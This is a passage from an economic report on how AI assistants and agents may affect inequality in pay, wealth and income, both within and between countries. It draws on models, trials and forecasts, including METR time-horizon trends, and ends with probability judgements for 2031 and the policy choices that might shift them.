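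The decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs is probably real in the United States and Denmark, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. The decline matters for inequality even if nobody's salary changes. In an office with salaries of $100,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $40,000, the highest is 2.5 times the lowest. If the firm stops filling the two junior posts, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and pay appears more equal because the figures leave out the people it didn't hire. Those people also lose years of learning the work, and early pay strongly influences lifetime earnings.

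### Who owns the machines

Income comes from capital as well as wages, and far fewer people own much capital than have a job. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation affects both kinds of income. When machines can do more tasks, firms demand more capital, which raises the return on wealth. People who already own a lot then accumulate wealth faster, while wages at the bottom can stagnate. Automation can therefore make incomes more unequal even when it affects all workers alike.

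*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, adapted this model to AI in Britain. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Better-off workers also hold more wealth and keep more of it in risky, high-return assets such as shares. The table gives the model's estimated changes in the Gini coefficient, on a scale where 100 means one person has everything.

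| Technology | Change in wage Gini | Change in wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

AI makes wages more equal because it takes over some of high earners' tasks and raises productivity overall, which helps low earners. It also makes wealth much less equal, with a slightly larger effect than earlier automation had. Suppose a manager earns £80,000 and has £600,000 invested, while a sales assistant earns £22,000 and has £5,000 invested. AI cuts the manager's salary by 5%, raises the assistant's by 3%, and adds one percentage point to the return on investments. The manager loses £4,000 in pay and gains £6,000 from investments, while the assistant gains £660 in pay and £50 from investments. The gap in pay shrinks by £4,660, but the gap in total income grows by £1,290.

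The fall in wage inequality depends on assuming that AI replaces people in exposed jobs. Rockall and colleagues note that many high-paid jobs look like jobs where AI would help the worker. When they allow for this, high earners lose less, low earners gain less or lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Wealth inequality rises in either case. They also assume that AI affects 30% of working hours, the same share as earlier automation, but they chose this figure for comparison and did not estimate it.

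Taxing capital is the obvious remedy. In an extended version of the model, in which firms decide how much AI to adopt, a 15% capital tax lowers the Gini coefficient by 3.4 points for wages and 3.7 for wealth. It also reduces output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%, because firms adopt less AI. Losses that large are a reason for caution about the tax, and perhaps about the model. The case against the tax depends almost entirely on how strongly firms respond to it, which no one has yet observed with AI.

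Ownership of AI may be more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) ranks skills as the most equally held source of income, capital next and AI services last, because training a leading model costs so much that a few companies dominate the market. If income shifts from wages to capital or AI services, total income can become more unequal even if each source is divided as before. Suppose the richest tenth receives 30% of all wages and 60% of all capital income. If wages make up 70% of national income, that tenth gets 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39% of the total. If AI pushes the wage share down to 50%, it gets 45%.

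Incomes are already unequal. In 2024, the richest fifth of US households received 52% of all income and the poorest fifth received 3%, according to a central banker's speech published by the BIS, an international organization of central banks.

Chen and Meng's earlier model combines the two halves of this argument, levelled skills and concentrated assets. Inequality can rise or fall in the model, which they presented as a mechanism rather than a conclusion about which will happen. They have since replaced that paper with the study of young workers.

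### The case that AI won't raise inequality

Sceptics have a reasonable reply to each of these concerns. AI threatens well-paid office work more than cleaning or bricklaying, and wage gaps shrink in both the IMF model's main scenario and Althoff and Reichardt's model. The overall effects on jobs are small. In ADP's records, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between late 2022 and mid-2026, compared with about 6% for all jobs. Some economists expect little disruption to come. Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would heavily affect only 5% of jobs within ten years, though assistants have become far more capable since.

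The sceptical case on ownership depends on why returns to capital rise. In these models, they rise because people don't supply much more capital when firms want more of it. If savers and foreign investors responded quickly, returns would fall back and more of the gain would go to workers and consumers. Competition between AI companies could have a similar effect. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast, and a company that must keep cutting prices passes much of the benefit to customers.

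*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* responds to the last point by arguing that AI companies may be charging little now to grow quickly, in which case today's prices don't show who will profit later. AI companies' customers also aren't necessarily poor. If a law firm's costs fall, its clients gain first, and low-paid workers such as cleaners rarely hire lawyers.

Those who doubt that AI will widen inequality have a stronger case on wages than on wealth. Several forces could plausibly narrow pay gaps, and two years of Danish records show no average effect on pay. No comparable force pushes ownership towards equality. Competition and extra saving could slow the rise in wealth inequality, but they would not give shares to people who have none.

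### Between countries

A country can lose in the same way a translator can. India and the Philippines earn much of their export income by selling software, call-centre and back-office services to richer countries, and these are among the tasks assistants do best. Most of the support agents who worked faster with AI suggestions in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study were in the Philippines.

Whether faster call-center agents benefit the Philippines depends on how their clients respond. Suppose answering a customer costs an American firm $6 at home and $2 in Manila. An assistant that halves the time per answer cuts the costs to $3 and $1. Sending the work abroad then saves $2 per answer instead of $4, and some firms may decide that this no longer justifies the trouble. If an AI agent can answer for 50 cents, neither office gets the work. But cheaper service may also lead firms to offer more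 of it, and Manila could end up serving more customers at a lower price.

AI assistants also lower entry barriers for countries. An assistant that writes fluent English lets workers in countries with few good English speakers compete for the same contracts. That would help those countries and erode an advantage that the Philippines and India have built over decades.

Profits are harder for poorer countries to share in, since most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) includes in its pessimistic scenario the possibility that a few corporations or nations control the most capable AI and take most of the wealth it creates. A government can tax the profits of companies based in its territory and use the money to support people who lose work. But if a call centre in Manila closes because an American company's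 AI agent now takes the calls, workers in the Philippines lose their wages while most of the profit is taxable elsewhere.

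## Forecasts for capability and income up to 2031

By the end of 2031, AI will probably have narrowed the gap between people who do the same task with the same tool, but total income will probably be less equal than in 2025. The pay gap among people in work is about as likely to widen as to narrow. Surveys of economists cover only the income part of this forecast, so the rest relies on the trials and a guess about what AI will be able to do.

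### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts for the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The forecasters were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

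Everyone read descriptions of three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows their median forecasts.

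| Measure (United States) | Starting point | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 61% | about 59% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $83,967 | $87,000 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 10.1% | 24.2% |

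In these forecasts, faster AI progress raises the median household's income and concentrates wealth. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the richest tenth to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, a level last seen in the late 1930s. They expect labour's share of income to fall to 45% by then, while the AI specialists expect it to fall to 40%.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. It measures inequality by wealth and labour's share of income, neither of which measures the pay gap between workers. The economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, so further AI progress may not bring their forecasts closer together.

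*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider range of outcomes. Its authors work at or with the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. They measure that share differently from Karger and colleagues. The median answer in their survey of US adults fits a middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4%.

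If the richest tenth receives 30% of wages and 60% of capital income, as in the earlier example, a fall of 3.5 points in labour's share (the economists' rapid scenario) would raise that tenth's share of national income by about one point. A fall of 15 points would raise it by 4.5 points.

In Althoff and Reichardt's wage model, the pay gap narrows at every speed of AI progress they consider, while in Hosseini and Lichtinger's it widens.

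Little of this has shown up in national statistics yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes the labour market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed, and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reported in September that labour's share had reached a record low before AI could have had much effect. A further fall would therefore not prove that AI caused it.

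Economists may have become more worried since the survey. In July 2026 hundreds of them called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). But a public appeal is weaker evidence than a numerical forecast, because people who disagree don't sign it.

### From advice to finished work

The most important change for these forecasts is the move from assistants that give advice to agents that finish long tasks. Nearly all the trials of AI and inequality tested assistants. An agent carries out the task itself, leaving the user to choose the goal and check the result.

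METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's new, harder tasks, which have checkable answers and are mostly in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

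At that rate it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, close to the trend before 2026, it would get there in mid-2030. Extending the faster rate to the end of 2031 gives about 1,800 working years, which is too implausible to use as a forecast.

The trend has stronger statistical support than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months.

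Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easy, and increases that nobody has measured yet may or may not be.

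Work inside companies is a harder test than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the companies' horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a lag of 18 months at METR's pace. The lag seems to be growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. These figures matter more than METR's for forecasting pay, since employers pay for their own messy tasks.

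Models' judgement is also improving, but from a low level. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent model was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier all models were clearly below it.

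Forecasts of AI ability go out of date quickly, and sometimes so do corrections to them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model's horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the prediction was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, though the comparison is loose because the figure comes from different tasks.

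### If AI mainly advises

The trials have tested this condition, and it still describes most workplaces in 2026. Assisted performance becomes more equal on well-defined tasks, as in Argentina, and can become less equal when users must choose among suggestions, as in Kenya. Unassisted capability depends on whether people ask for explanations or finished answers.

Pay should change slowly, as it has in Denmark. Total income would depend mainly on other changes in wages and wealth, though AI would shift a little of it towards capital.

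### If AI does most of the job

Suppose an AI agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes an expert 27 hours, and the expert needs two hours to check the result. If the expert redoes the failures by hand, the task takes 15.5 hours on average (2 + 0.5 × 27). A novice who could neither do the task nor check it goes from never succeeding to succeeding half the time, but can't tell which results are correct. The novice's output has increased more, but an employer might reasonably trust only the expert's work.

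The gap in assisted performance depends on how reliable agents are and how hard their work is to check. An expert's check adds little when agents are 99% reliable, but at 50% it is most of what the customer pays for, and the gap could widen, as the drafting example with two tasks suggests. No trial has yet compared weaker and stronger people who each manage a capable agent for months.

People's ability to work without AI would probably become less equal. Those who already know the work can keep learning from the agent's results, as the experienced patent lawyers did, while beginners lose the tasks they used to practise on. Easier entry to the occupation could narrow the pay gap among those still employed, but firms would need fewer beginners.

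The owners of AI would receive a larger share of total income. Many businesses now rent their AI from a few outside suppliers instead of buying their own machines, and Leigh warns that these suppliers could become toll roads across the economy. Competition between them would limit how much they could charge.

### If AI surpasses nearly everyone at most paid tasks

With equal access, the quality of finished work would then depend very little on who asked for it. People would still differ in taste and goals. They might still learn skills for pleasure, as they learn chess, but they would have less reason to learn them for a wage.

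Pay will depend on which tasks are left for people to do. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the US labour force to 57% by 2050. Pay could become more equal among people in those jobs while falling relative to profits. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which output grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute. Most people's income would then depend on what they own and what governments pay them, and the trials of AI assistants provide no evidence about that.

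### A judgement for the end of 2031

The probabilities below are judgements, not the output of a model. They cover rich countries and assume that nearly everyone can afford a capable assistant and that ordinary agents are widely available. Forecasts of assisted performance compare people who have the tool with similar people who don't. All other forecasts compare 2031 with 2025, whatever caused the change.

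The column headings give the probability that each condition will best describe paid work by 2031. The 20% for AI that surpasses nearly everyone is higher than the economists' 14% for their rapid scenario, partly because it allows another year. The economists also answered when the longest measured horizon was only about five hours, and the software part of their slow scenario now looks nearly met, four years early. However, the companies' own data show that real work lags far behind tests. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Karger and colleagues, the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047.

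| Gap and direction | AI mainly advises (30%) | AI does most of the job (50%) | AI surpasses nearly everyone (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance on the same task: narrower | 80% | 65% | 90% | 75% |
| Unassisted capability: wider | 50% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Pay among full-time employees: narrower | 45% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Earnings of all working-age adults: wider | 50% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
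| Total income before tax: wider | 60% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Total income after tax and benefits: wider | 50% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

The last column is the weighted average across the three conditions, rounded to the nearest five. For total income before tax, 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 73.5, which rounds to 75.

The main reason to expect narrower gaps in assisted performance is that gaps narrowed in most of the trials that Benzell and Myers list. The probability that gaps narrow across the whole population is lower, about 60%, because people do different jobs and educated workers use AI more even when it is free.

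Gaps in unassisted capability are more likely to widen because weaker learners seem somewhat more likely to let the AI do the work. The figure isn't higher because that evidence comes from short trials and a tutor that holds back answers can prevent much of the harm.

Among employees, easier entry into skilled jobs tends to reduce pay inequality, while large time savings in expert jobs tend to increase it. The 55% forecast is close to even odds. Including adults without work changes the outlook, mainly because firms seem to adjust to AI by hiring fewer young people.

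The forecast for total income depends mostly on who owns capital. Taxes and benefits already offset part of any rise in inequality, so the after-tax figure is lower.

### What would settle the forecasts

| Gap | Statistic that would settle it | Early sign that should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | Median change in the gap, in points, between weaker and stronger halves in randomized trials published in 2030 and 2031 | A repeat of the Kenyan trial with a current agent. If weaker owners lose again, 75% should fall to about 60% |
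| Unassisted capability | Gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, in 2029 against 2025 | A trial of two years or more in which weaker learners with an ordinary assistant keep pace. That would bring 60% below 50% |
| Pay among employees | Ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of full-time pay in the median OECD country | Pay falling in occupations that AI has made easier to enter. That would raise 55% to about 65% |
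| Earnings of all adults | Gini coefficient of earnings, counting people without work as zero | The 19% shortfall in young Americans' employment in exposed jobs. If it halves while AI improves, 65% should fall to 50%; if it spreads to older workers, it should rise to 75% |
| Total income | Richest tenth's share of income before tax, and the Gini coefficient of income after tax | US labour share, on the economists' measure. Below 52% by 2029, 75% should rise to 85%; above 55.5%, it should fall to 60% |

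PISA covers only teenagers, and its score gaps can widen for reasons unrelated to AI. It can therefore show whether those gaps grew or shrank, but not whether AI was the cause. National income figures for 2031 will not appear until 2032 or 2033.

### Choices that would move the probabilities

The forecast already assumes that people can afford an assistant, so free access would affect it less than readers might expect. If that assumption failed and only well-off people could run many capable agents, the probability of narrower gaps in assisted performance would drop from 75% to perhaps 55%.

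Software design probably has the largest effect on unassisted capability. If most schools used tutors that give hints and checked that pupils also practised without AI, the probability of a wider gap might fall from 60% to 45%. The drop would be smaller if pupils did their homework with an ordinary chatbot.

Short courses in using AI have done little so far. Teaching people to judge their own accuracy looks more promising, but no large trial has tested it. Economists' favourite policy was retraining displaced workers, which 72% supported. Their median estimate is that retraining would raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point by 2030, offsetting about a third of the fall they expect. That might lower the probability of a wider earnings gap among all adults from 65% to 60%.

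Changes in tax and ownership would affect the income forecasts most. Karger and colleagues also asked about paying every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. Someone who spends $80,000 a year would pay about $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back, so anyone who spends less would come out ahead if pre-tax prices and the amount people work stayed the same. A transfer of that size could lower the probability of a wider after-tax income gap from 60% to about 35%. It wouldn't change who owns capital, but a public fund that held shares for everyone would, so the fund would also affect income before tax.

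These gains come with drawbacks that people weigh differently. Economists expected the monthly payment to reduce the number of people working, and 37% of them supported it, compared with 48% of the public. In the IMF's model, a tax on capital narrowed gaps but greatly reduced output. Economists put the chance that any of the six policies in the survey would become law by the end of 2026 at 15% or less, though some respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make cash payments inevitable.
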